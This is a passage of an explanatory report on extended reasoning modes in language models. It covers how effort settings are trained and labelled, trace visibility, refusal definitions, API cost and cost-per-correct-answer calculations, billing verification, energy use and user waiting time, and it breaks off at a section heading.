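# Extended reasoning modes in language models: cost, transparency and refusals

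## What an extended reasoning mode is and what has to be decided about it

A language model is a program that continues text. An ordinary chat model starts answering a question immediately. In an extended reasoning mode, the model first writes a reasoning trace, a passage of working that is often far longer than the answer. In the trace it tries approaches, checks results and revisits mistakes. Most leading models of 2026 have such a mode, and some have no other. The hosting provider Tinfoil lists two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, as reasoning on every request. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) uses "reasoning" to mean the intermediate text a model produces and advises against assuming that the model reasons as people do.

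### Tokens, and why writing first can help

A token is a unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has about 160,000, according to its model card. To write, the model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end.

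Each pass through this loop involves a roughly fixed amount of computation. A model that must calculate 17 × 24 immediately has very few passes in which to find the product. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, each step is easy, and the last one only adds two numbers already in the text. Writing out more steps also gives the model a chance to notice an error before repeating it in the answer.

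The gains can be large. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on a hard American school mathematics contest. It solved 63% of the problems with reasoning on, writing about 11,400 tokens per problem, and 24% with reasoning off, writing about 4,100. The returns diminish, though. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), which introduced the mode in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported that accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. At that rate, each doubling of the trace adds about the same number of points but takes twice as many additional tokens as the previous doubling.

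More reasoning can also change how a model fails before it reduces the number of wrong actions. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams must take the right actions on a simulated bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. With the 4,096-token limit, teams ran out of time less often than without reasoning (41 episodes against 75) but took wrong actions slightly more often (109 against 97).

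### From o1 to effort settings

OpenAI's o1 popularised the mode in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and published its training recipe, which Raschka summarises. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek tried using the trace as a training signal but left it out because it did not help. Rewards for the final answer and its format were enough for the model to learn to backtrack and correct itself, so nothing in this recipe rewarded the trace for accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

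In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet let users turn reasoning on or off within a single model. Developers could cap the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens, and users could read the trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, came later that year with low, medium and high effort settings. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, each with five or six settings. In its current documentation, OpenAI lists values from "none" to "max" and warns that the choice depends on the model.

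Models now make part of this decision themselves, though for now somebody still has to pick a setting. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to reason at all, and the effort setting changes how readily and how deeply it does so. Fully automatic selection has worked less well. Raschka judges GPT-5's "Auto" mode "more miss than hit" and could no longer find it in the interface.

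### How a model learns an effort setting

An effort setting can reach the model as a single line of text. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that gpt-oss receives the words "Reasoning: low" in its system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. The same line would do little in a model that wasn't trained to respond to it. OpenAI has not published its method for this training, but Raschka describes two common methods. Developers can train the model on examples that pair each label with a reasoning trace of the desired length, or they can make the reward depend on the label.

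The second route is easy to write down. If *r* is the reward for the answer, *N* the number of tokens and *e* the requested effort, the model trains on something like

*R = r − λ(e) · N*

where λ(e), the charge per token, is high for low effort and low for high effort. Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ is 0.0001 at low effort. A correct answer after 5,000 tokens then earns 0.5, and the same answer after 1,000 tokens earns 0.9. Raschka offers this as the likely form for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab that takes effort as a number between 0 and 1; the company has not disclosed its exact formula.

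*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes (no reasoning, "Think High" and "Think Max"). DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, using a different length penalty and limit on context (the amount of text the model can take in) for each mode. It then trained one final model to imitate the specialists. "Think Max" also inserts an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Another company's model given the same instruction would not have had this training.

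Moonshot AI set a token budget for each training problem of Kimi K3. According to Raschka, on simple checkable tasks a correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over budget earned −1, even if it was correct. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says the developers trained with a generous budget first, then tightened it to get the lower effort levels, and did this in three domains. The nine resulting specialist models became the teachers of a single model, with the teacher for each task depending on its domain and effort level.

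Qwen3 has a cruder control, applied from outside the model. When the trace reaches a limit set by the user, the software interrupts it, inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now, and lets the model continue. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that Alibaba never explicitly trained the model to answer from an unfinished trace. The ability appeared once the model had learned to answer both with and without a trace. NVIDIA did train Nemotron 3 Ultra for such interruptions, using traces cut off at random points.

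A reasoning trace sometimes needs an external limit. JetBrains ran the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 for comparison in its *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). On a fair number of prompts, the models kept reasoning until they filled the available context and gave no answer, so the evaluators imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens. Another option is to state a limit in the prompt, though the model may not keep to it. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) caution that a shorter trace may only show that the model stopped sooner, not that it reasoned more efficiently.

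### One label, several meanings

Because models are trained differently, the labels do not carry over from one model to another, as the available settings show. The first four rows below come from the hosting provider T-Systems, and the last comes from Moonshot AI.

| Model | Settings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh | medium |
| gpt-oss-120b | low, medium, high | medium |
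| Qwen 3.8 27B | none, low, medium, xhigh | low |
| Mistral Small 4 | none, high | none |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max | max |

"High" is the top reasoning setting of gpt-oss, the middle one of Kimi K3 and the only one at which Mistral Small 4 reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight models, found that "high" is the lowest setting at which GLM-5.2 reasons. Switching models while leaving the setting at "high" may therefore change the amount of reasoning a great deal.

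A reasoning setting of "none" is hardly better defined. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared two ways of getting zero reasoning tokens from the same models: switching the mode off, and leaving it on while supplying an empty trace. For some models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty trace than with the mode off. Models can also reason in the answer itself. Wang and colleagues had another model judge responses from three small Qwen3 models with reasoning off, and it found working-out in the visible text of 92 to 100% of them.

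The effort setting may affect more than the reasoning trace. Anthropic defines effort as control over how many tokens Claude spends on a response. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, developers using Claude Opus 5 can switch reasoning off and still set effort, up to "high". Sun and colleagues found that in agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, higher effort made models check their own work more often.

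Documentation does not always make clear what a setting does. Together AI, which hosts Kimi K3, lists it as a model whose reasoning users can turn off, while Moonshot AI states that reasoning is always on. A quick way to check is to send the same twenty or so requests at each setting and record the exact model version, the provider, the number of reasoning tokens and the length of the visible answer. If two settings give the same counts, they may well be the same setting under different names.

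### Raw, summarised and hidden traces

A raw trace is the reasoning text as the model generated it. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw trace but encrypted passages with potentially harmful content. A summarised trace is a shorter rewrite of the raw one. Ronacher presumes that a simpler model redacts and summarises the traces of closed models. If the trace is hidden, the user sees only the answer.

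A hidden reasoning trace still takes time to generate, and providers usually bill its tokens as output. According to the reseller APIYI, the display option returns a summary by default in Claude Opus 4.6 and an empty field in Opus 4.7 and 4.8, where the user notices only a pause before the answer.

Developers also have to decide whether to store the traces. An application that uses Kimi K3 should send the model's earlier traces back with each new turn. In Moonshot AI's example, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its trace but reports only three. If the user then asks for the other two, the model can name them only if the application has kept the trace. A product may therefore need to store the trace even if it hides it from users.

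### Refusal, over-refusal and abstention

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request on grounds of harm, such as a request for a synthesis route to a nerve agent. An over-refusal declines a harmless request on the same grounds, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux machine and gets a warning about violence. In an abstention, the model declines because it doesn't know the answer rather than on grounds of harm, as when someone asks for the birthday of an obscure nineteenth-century mayor.

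Published counts often don't separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones, or the model's behavior from that of the product around it. Moonshot AI reports 10 refusals for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 for GPT-5.5 on a coding benchmark of 80 tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. It does not sort the tasks into harmful and harmless, so readers can't calculate either a harmful-request refusal rate or an over-refusal rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's 10 refusals also involved its "cyber guard", a safeguard for cybersecurity requests, so they may reflect the product as much as the model.

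Tool-use tuning is further training that teaches a model to call tools over several steps. For example, a model with this training can answer a question about today's exchange rate by sending a query to a search engine and reading the result. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes letting Qwen3 make whole sequences of tool calls with real feedback from the environment.

### Three causes that look alike

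A "reasoning model" has usually been trained to reason, and often tuned to use tools. Both change its weights, and the changes remain when the user switches reasoning off. People often attribute differences in behavior between such a model and an older one to the reasoning trace, but the training may also cause them.

Wang and colleagues trained copies of one small Qwen2.5 model on different data and tested them on 500 mathematics problems. The copy trained only on direct answers scored 53%. A copy trained on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning traces scored 86% with reasoning on and 77% with it off, so it kept 24 points of its 33-point lead without the reasoning mode. Some of those 24 points came from reasoning at answer time, not just from training. With reasoning off, the mixed copy still wrote nearly seven times as many tokens as the direct-answer copy (2,971 against 430), and much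 of that text was visibly reasoning.

The effect of extended reasoning is harder to isolate when a model also uses tools. Anthropic credited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress at the video game Pokémon Red to both extended thinking and agent training, but it compared the model with earlier ones that lacked the reasoning mode, which doesn't show how much each contributed.

The three need different comparisons. Testing reasoning at answer time means running one model with the mode on and off and keeping everything else fixed, including the tools. Testing either kind of training requires versions of the model from before and after that training, compared at the same setting. Few buyers can do this second test, because companies seldom release the intermediate versions. That is why any claim about "reasoning" that rests on two different products should be distrusted.

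### The decisions, in order

The first decision is how much to spend, because the effort setting largely determines how many tokens the model writes. The second is how long users can wait, since a setting that fits the budget may still be too slow for someone watching a chat window. The third is how much of the reasoning to show, within what the provider returns. A company that needs raw traces may have to change models and then revisit the first two decisions. The last step is testing, which should cover refusals of harmful requests, over-refusals, accuracy and abstention. The results hold only for the configuration tested, so a refusal rate measured at "low" is weak evidence about the same model at "max" and even weaker evidence about its successor.

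## Calculating what the reasoning costs

Companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface for other software, usually set two prices per token. One applies to input, the text the model reads, and a higher one applies to output, the text it writes. Reasoning counts as output, so one call costs

*input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price*

This example uses illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A user sends a 500-token question, and the model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer. The question costs $0.0015, the reasoning $0.09 and the answer $0.0045, for a total of $0.096. Without the reasoning, the call costs $0.006, a sixteenth as much. For 100,000 calls a month, the total is $9,600 with reasoning and $600 without it.

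The comparison assumes the answer stays the same length when reasoning is off. If the model reasons in the visible answer, as Wang and colleagues' Qwen3 models did, the customer pays the output price for that text too.

### List prices and billing rules

The table shows the cost of the same call (500 input, 300 answer and 6,000 reasoning tokens) at list prices from late 2026. The list prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* page and its launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and from OpenAI's *Pricing* page.

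| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Call with reasoning | Call without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.256 | $0.016 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.128 | $0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.064 | $0.004 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $0.320 | $0.020 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $0.128 | $0.008 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.008 | $0.0005 |

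Reasoning multiplies the cost by 16 or 17 in every row, because output costs five or six times as much as input. The last column is not always an option, because Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn reasoning off. They may still skip it on a simple question.

List prices change often enough to make old cost estimates unreliable. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model by a fifth between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI promised to keep its promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol until at least November 21, 2026. Both companies charge half price for batches of requests that can wait, and double for a faster mode on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For very long prompts, OpenAI doubles the input price of its newest models and raises the output price by half. Anthropic's recent models have no such surcharge.

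Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a user who sees a summarised trace pays for all the reasoning tokens the model generated, not the tokens in the summary, so the billed count won't match the text on the screen. Hiding the summary as well makes the answer start sooner but saves no money. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives the same rule for OpenAI's hidden traces. The reseller OpenRouter also counts reasoning as output, according to its *Reasoning Tokens*.

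The output token count in the usage report returned with each response is the number to use for calculating cost. In OpenAI's example, the report lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. Adding the two figures would nearly double the estimate, while counting only the 162 tokens in the visible answer would miss 86% of the output.

Developers can also set a hard limit on output, which covers both the reasoning and the answer. Anthropic describes the effort setting as soft guidance and recommends this limit to anyone who needs a firm ceiling on spending. A single call then costs at most its input cost plus the output price multiplied by the limit. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first, which at $15 per million comes to $0.375, about four times the cost of the example. If the limit is much lower, the model may reach it while still reasoning, and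 the customer pays for the tokens without getting an answer.

### Agents pay for their history again

An agent calls the model many times. After each call, the software runs whatever tool the model asked for, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. If the first prompt has *n* tokens and each step adds *a* more, an agent that takes *K* steps pays for

*K · n + a · K(K − 1) / 2*

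input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose an agent starts from a 2,000-token prompt. At each step, the model writes 800 reasoning tokens and a 200-token tool call, and the tool returns 1,300 tokens. If the software drops the reasoning after each step, the history grows by 1,500 tokens per step. At the illustrative prices, 20 steps use 325,000 input tokens ($0.975) and 20,000 output tokens ($0.30), for a total of about $1.28. Forty steps cost $4.35, more than three times as much. Tool descriptions also count as input. Anthropic's set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to each request, or about $0.40 over 20 steps.

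Anthropic requires developers to send the reasoning back unchanged while the model works through a series of tool calls, and OpenAI strongly recommends doing so. If the provider counts all the returned reasoning as input, each step in the example adds 2,300 tokens and the 20-step run costs $1.73. But OpenAI ignores returned reasoning that it judges irrelevant, so the reported input at each step is a better guide than the formula.

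Prompt caching makes the history much cheaper. The provider keeps the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. At Anthropic's standard rates, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price and reading it back costs a tenth. With caching, the 20-step run falls from $1.28 to about $0.50. Newer models have larger discounts, with cache reads at a twentieth of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. But turning reasoning on or off partway through a conversation invalidates the cache, so the provider charges full price for the history on the next call.

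Once caching makes the history cheap, output is again most of the bill. Anthropic prices an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5, using 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, at $0.705, including $0.08 for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to $0.525, 71% of which is output. However, switching reasoning off can raise the bill if the agent then takes more steps.

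### A lower price can mean a higher bill

The formula needs token counts, which a price list doesn't supply. To measure how much this matters, *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the total cost of every pair of eight models on each of twelve tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and work by agents. In 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost across all the tasks was 38% higher.

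The first version of the paper, which covered nine tasks, includes an example that can be checked by hand. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a probability problem about a lottery, with visible answers of similar length (562 and 586 tokens). But Chen and colleagues counted 461 reasoning tokens for GPT-5.2 and 11,749 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash's output therefore cost more despite its lower price per token, at 3.7 cents ($3 per million tokens) compared with 1.4 cents for GPT-5.2 ($14 per million).

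All the providers in the study, including Google, billed reasoning tokens at the output price. To see how far reasoning explained the reversals, the study recalculated every bill with those tokens free. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs. The second version of the study added agents and found that the number of steps was another large contributor, as one model could take ten times as many steps as another on the same request.

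In the paper's most dramatic comparison, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of general knowledge, despite a lower list price, but Haiku ran with reasoning off. On the same test, Gemini cost about six times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason. The models also ran at different effort settings, with GPT-5.2 at "high" and GPT-5 Mini at "medium", and the study compared their costs but not their accuracy. The results therefore show that list prices are a poor guide to bills, but not which model is the better value.

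An earlier comparison had similar results. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that models with downloadable weights used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. The extra tokens sometimes cancelled out the downloadable models' lower prices.

The same model can cost a different amount each time it answers the same question. Chen and colleagues ran each of 60 contest problems six times on GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest gap was 9.7 times, on a problem given to GPT-5 Mini. The length of a question also doesn't help much in predicting its cost. Forecasts based on prompt length were off by an average of $0.0394 per question, compared with $0.0398 for guessing each model's average cost.

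A practical way to estimate the cost is to run a random sample of real requests at the planned effort setting and apply the formula to the token counts in the usage reports. The sample should be larger than most people would guess. On several tasks, the standard deviation of the cost per question for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than twice the mean. When the standard deviation is twice the mean, a sample of 100 requests gives the average cost to within roughly 40% either way, and a sample of 400 gives it to within 20%. Hand-picked examples are worse than a small random sample, because people tend to pick typical requests and much of the money goes on unusual ones.

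### Cost per correct answer

A setting with a lower price per call can still cost more per correct answer. Cost per correct answer is total spending on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of correct answers. If one setting costs $0.02 a call and is right half the time, each correct answer costs $0.04. If another costs $0.03 a call and is right 90% of the time, each correct answer costs about $0.033.

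*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) applied this measure to the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each problem five times with the effort setting at "high" and five times with no effort setting in the request. Moon also ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 once per problem with no effort setting.

| Request | Correct | Mean cost per call | Median | 95th percentile | Cost per correct answer |
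|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no setting | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.018 | $0.051 | $0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no setting | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.041 | $0.244 | $0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, "high" | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.042 | $0.317 | $0.087 |
| Claude Fable 5, no setting | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.105 | $0.727 | $0.216 |

The two Sonnet rows show costs of $0.087 and $0.077 per correct answer. This 13% difference isn't a clean test of effort, because Anthropic's documentation gives "high" as Sonnet 5's default, so both requests had the same documented effort level and reasoning mode.

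The explicit "high" requests still cost $0.0103 more per call (95% confidence interval $0.0020 to $0.0197). Moon can't explain why. The explicit request was queued first in every pair, so call order or a temporary change in the service may have contributed. The difference in accuracy was 1.3 percentage points (interval −2.7 to +4.7), which is consistent with either a real gain or a small loss.

Moon calls what the customer buys a "contract", which consists of the exact model, effort setting (or lack of one), output limit, prompt, price schedule and date. Leaving out the effort setting has different effects on different models. According to documentation that Moon collected in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra defaulted to medium effort and Claude Sonnet 5 to high. Claude Opus 4.8 also defaulted to high effort, but it did no reasoning if the request also left out the separate reasoning field. A cost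 estimate should therefore record what the request left out as well as what it specified.

Moon reports one comparison of two real effort levels, on five problems. GPT-5.4-mini solved four of the five at both levels, at an average cost per call of $0.010 on "low" and $0.041 on "high". Five problems are too few to show whether the extra effort improves accuracy.

Cost per call is misleading on its own because it can favor a request that never produces a correct answer. On one problem in the main experiment, Sonnet 5 with no effort setting gave the same wrong answer five times, for less than a tenth of a cent each. With effort set to "high", it gave some equally cheap wrong answers and one correct answer that cost $0.39, about 600 times as much.

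The same case shows a weakness in cost per correct answer, because paying for more attempts may not help on a problem that the model gets wrong every time. The measure is also an average, so it doesn't show the price of the last few correct answers. Claude Fable 5 got two more problems right than GPT-5.6 Terra and cost $5.78 more over the 30 problems, or $2.89 for each additional correct answer. With so few problems the difference in accuracy could be luck, but this is the right calculation for a buyer choosing between two models. Whether $2.89 is a lot depends on what a wrong answer costs, which neither measure includes. That cost could range from nothing for a mistake in a draft email to more than the whole month's API bill for a mistake in a tax return.

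### Budgeting for the expensive calls

The median call in Moon's experiment cost much less than the mean. For Sonnet 5 with no effort setting, a budget for 1,000 calls would be $41 using the median and $70 using the mean. The median gives too low a budget because the total depends heavily on unusually expensive calls. The 95th percentile, the cost that 95% of calls stay at or below, was $0.244, about six times the median.

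One of Claude Fable 5's 30 calls cost $1.99, which was 31% of what Moon spent on that model's run.

Most of the gap between the two Sonnet requests also comes from the tail. Their medians were less than a tenth of a cent apart, but their 95th percentiles were $0.317 and $0.244. Someone who tried each request on a few ordinary problems would probably have found no difference in cost.

The mean multiplied by the expected number of calls therefore gives a forecast of total spending. Alerts, spending limits for individual users and the hard limit on output need to be based on the 95th percentile or higher. A company that charges its customers a flat fee per question has a particular reason to look at the tail, since a few customers with hard questions could use up the margin on all the rest. Small samples provide little information about the far end of the tail. Moon declined to report a 99th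 percentile from 30 problems and required at least 100.

### Why a buyer cannot check the count

All these calculations rely on the token count that the provider reports. As *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out, the customer has the prompt, the final answer and that count, but not the text that was counted. A provider could report more tokens than the model wrote, or have the model write more than the question needs, and the customer couldn't distinguish either from the model working on a hard question. A summary of the reasoning can't be used to check the count, because its length isn't the length of the trace, and at Anthropic a different model writes it.

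Customers can check the arithmetic on their bills. Moon recalculated the cost of every call in the main session from the usage reports, and the totals matched the balances in the providers' billing consoles to the cent. This rules out a mistake between the usage report and the bill, but not a mistake in the provider's own count, which both are based on.

Researchers have proposed ways to check the token count itself. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating how long the hidden reasoning should be and comparing the estimate with the bill. Because the length varies so much between runs of the same question, this method is better suited to catching large overcounts across many calls than a small excess on one. *CoIn* (2025) proposes having a trusted third party check digital fingerprints of the hidden tokens, which requires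 the provider's cooperation. In experiments, this method detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. *Token Inflation* (2026) concludes that more transparency cannot by itself guarantee accurate counts while the provider controls the evidence.

Most customers will have to accept the provider's count of reasoning tokens, which may be accurate even though they can't verify it. They can still watch for changes by running the same 50 or so requests every month, with the same settings, and comparing the average number of reasoning tokens. A jump might come from a model update, a new default or a billing error, and all three are worth asking the provider about. A company that needs to count the tokens itself can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, where it has the whole reasoning trace.

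### Energy

Reasoning also uses more electricity, mostly because the model writes more. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured one model on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with reasoning on and off. The energy per token differed by less than 0.4%, but on hard contest problems the model wrote 75% more tokens with reasoning on and used 313 kilojoules per problem instead of 178. On an easier set of mathematics problems, it used 54 kilojoules instead of 44. The increase can be much larger when a reasoning model is compared with one that doesn't reason. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that a small Qwen3.5 model, which reasons by default, used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models on consumer hardware.

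Energy may also rise faster than the length of the trace, because the model computes each new token from all the text before it. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that doubling the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B from about 2,000 tokens to 4,000 multiplies the energy by 3.35. But accuracy rose from 3% to 14%, so the energy per correct answer fell. The energy figures are estimates from a formula for a very small model, and the Blackwell measurements show no such rise per token. The absolute figures differ even more, from under 0.1 joules per token for the small model to about 30 in the Blackwell study, so a buyer can't apply one system's figure to another.

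Training adds to the total before anyone sends a request. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of Olmo 3 32B, an open model. The final training of the reasoning version took about 97,000 GPU hours, compared with 7,100 for the ordinary one, excluding a training stage that the two shared. Most of the energy went into generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

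## Measuring how long users wait

Reasoning tokens lengthen the wait as well as the bill, because a model writes them one after another. The time for one call is roughly

*queueing + reading the prompt + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / tokens per second*

At 80 tokens a second, the 6,000 reasoning tokens in the earlier example take 75 seconds to generate, and the 300-token answer takes under 4. With reasoning off, the user would wait about 4 seconds plus the first two terms.

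Reading the prompt is usually quick, since the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once. Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, timed three small reasoning models on an NVIDIA computer of the kind used in robots. The models wrote 2.4 to 7.3 times as many tokens as they read, but writing took 192 to 569 times as long as reading. According to the formula fitted to these timings, the largest model takes 0.8 seconds to read a 500-token prompt and 188 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. These ratios won't hold for hosted models, which are far faster and often have longer prompts. But their writing time probably also grows almost linearly with the number of tokens written, so doubling the reasoning would roughly double the time spent writing.

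Queueing time depends on how busy the provider is. *JS²* (2026) reports that as more requests run at once, queueing replaces writing as the largest delay in the model service. A test at a quiet hour can therefore make a setting look faster than it will be for most users.

### First word and finished answer

Most chat products stream their output, showing text as the model writes it. In the example, a user who can't see the trace looks at a blank screen or a progress indicator for 75 seconds before the answer starts, and the answer finishes at about 79 seconds. If the product streams the raw trace, text appears almost immediately, but the answer starts and finishes at the same times.

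A log should record when the user sends the request, when text first appears, and when the answer begins and ends. Engineers often track only the "time to first token". If that token belongs to a hidden reasoning trace, the log may show a wait of one second when the user waited 75.

When a person reads an answer as it streams, the time until the answer starts matters more than the time until it finishes. People read about four words a second, so they will rarely catch up with a model that produces 80 tokens a second. The time until the answer finishes matters more when a program needs the complete answer before it can continue.

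Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied only the time to the first word. They gave 240 people the same model, GPT-4o, held back each response for 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then released the text at a fixed speed. About a quarter of participants noticed a delay at 2 seconds and about 80% at 20 seconds. Those with the longer delays also rated the responses as more thoughtful, so user ratings can't replace direct measurements of waiting time.

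The log should include the median and the 95th percentile, as with cost. Chen and colleagues found that the longest run of a question was, on average, 2.6 times as long as the shortest. At that ratio, one attempt could take 45 seconds and another nearly two minutes.

### Agents also wait for their tools

In an agent, running tools adds to the wait at every step. The model's share of the total time varies widely, even within programming. In *JS²*, the model took 99.87% of the time on short coding exercises, where the code runs very quickly. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents that also had to start up a working environment and run test suites, and the model took only 40 to 45% of the time. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an agent operated a simulated desktop, and the desktop took over 70% of the time.

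The model's share of the wait limits how much time a lower effort setting can save. Halving the model's time shortens the wait by 21% if the model takes 42% of it, and by 45% if it takes 90%. Lower effort can also change the number of steps, so the whole task needs to be timed, not just one call.

A few slow tool calls may account for most of the rest of the wait. *TraceLab* (2026) found that tool calls in coding agents took 16.8 seconds on average. For Claude, 70% of calls took less than a second, while the 4.9% that took more than a minute made up 92% of all tool time. When an agent is slow, it makes sense to check for these long calls before changing the effort setting.

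### Two sets of timings

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested four chat products on eye charts. Most charts showed 61 copies of the letter E, and the model had to report which way each one pointed. Operators used a stopwatch to time each trial in the products' "Fast" and "Thinking" modes.

Grok's median time rose from 8 to 85 seconds, and its accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6%. Gemini's median time rose from 11 to 46 seconds, and its accuracy from 43.0% to 64.4%. GPT's median time rose from 70 to 104 seconds, but its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. The mode names were a poor guide to speed, since GPT's Fast mode took longer than Gemini's Thinking mode.

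The times include the operators' own handling, and the operators didn't always record the model version. The thousands of letters also make GPT's loss of accuracy look like stronger evidence than it is, because the models often gave every letter on a chart the same direction, right or wrong. GPT's 3.7-point loss is equivalent to misreading about five charts out of 130. Grok's gain is much too large for a few charts to explain.

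In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents 500 questions, each about one figure from a company's financial reports. The agents could search the web and a financial database.

| Model | Median wait, base mode | Median wait, reasoning mode | Increase | Accuracy, base to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.9 s | 31.2 s | 3.2× | 80.2% to 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6 s | 25.0 s | 1.3× | 81.8% to 86.0% |
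| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.2 s | 25.5 s | 1.2× | 88.0% to 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9 s | 44.5 s | 1.2× | 86.6% to 90.6% |

GPT-5.2 has by far the largest proportional increase, partly because it was so fast without reasoning. With reasoning on, it was still faster than Gemini. The extra seconds are more useful to a buyer than the ratio. GPT-5.2 took 21 seconds longer for 9 more points of accuracy, and Opus took 4 seconds longer for 2.8 more points.

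The reasoning settings differed between models. Kim and Huang set GPT-5.2 to "high" effort and capped Claude's reasoning at 8,000 tokens. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so they used "low" for its base mode, and the table probably understates how much reasoning adds to its wait. All four models now have successors. The table is more useful for showing that the delay differs greatly between products than for predicting the delay of any current one.

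### Putting a price on the wait

To compare a slower setting with a more expensive one, Sun and colleagues add the value of the user's time to the API bill:

*full cost = API bill + hourly wage × output tokens / (3,600 × tokens per second)*

In the running example, generating 6,300 output tokens takes 79 seconds. At the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, that much of the user's time is worth $0.73. Adding the API charge of $0.096 brings the full cost to $0.83, of which waiting makes up 88%. Without reasoning, the full cost is about $0.04.

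The proportions are similar in Sun and colleagues' own example, in which GPT-5.6 Terra works on tasks in a computer terminal. Waiting accounts for over 80% of the full cost at every setting shown. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest effort setting tested cost $1.24 per task in API charges and $4.62 with waiting included.

The formula counts only the time the model spends writing, but users can also wait while a request queues, the model processes the prompt and tools run. For agents like those in *AgentCgroup*, the true wait would be more than twice the formula's estimate. However, the formula also counts every second of waiting as lost, even if the user does something else in the meantime.

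### What users do while they wait

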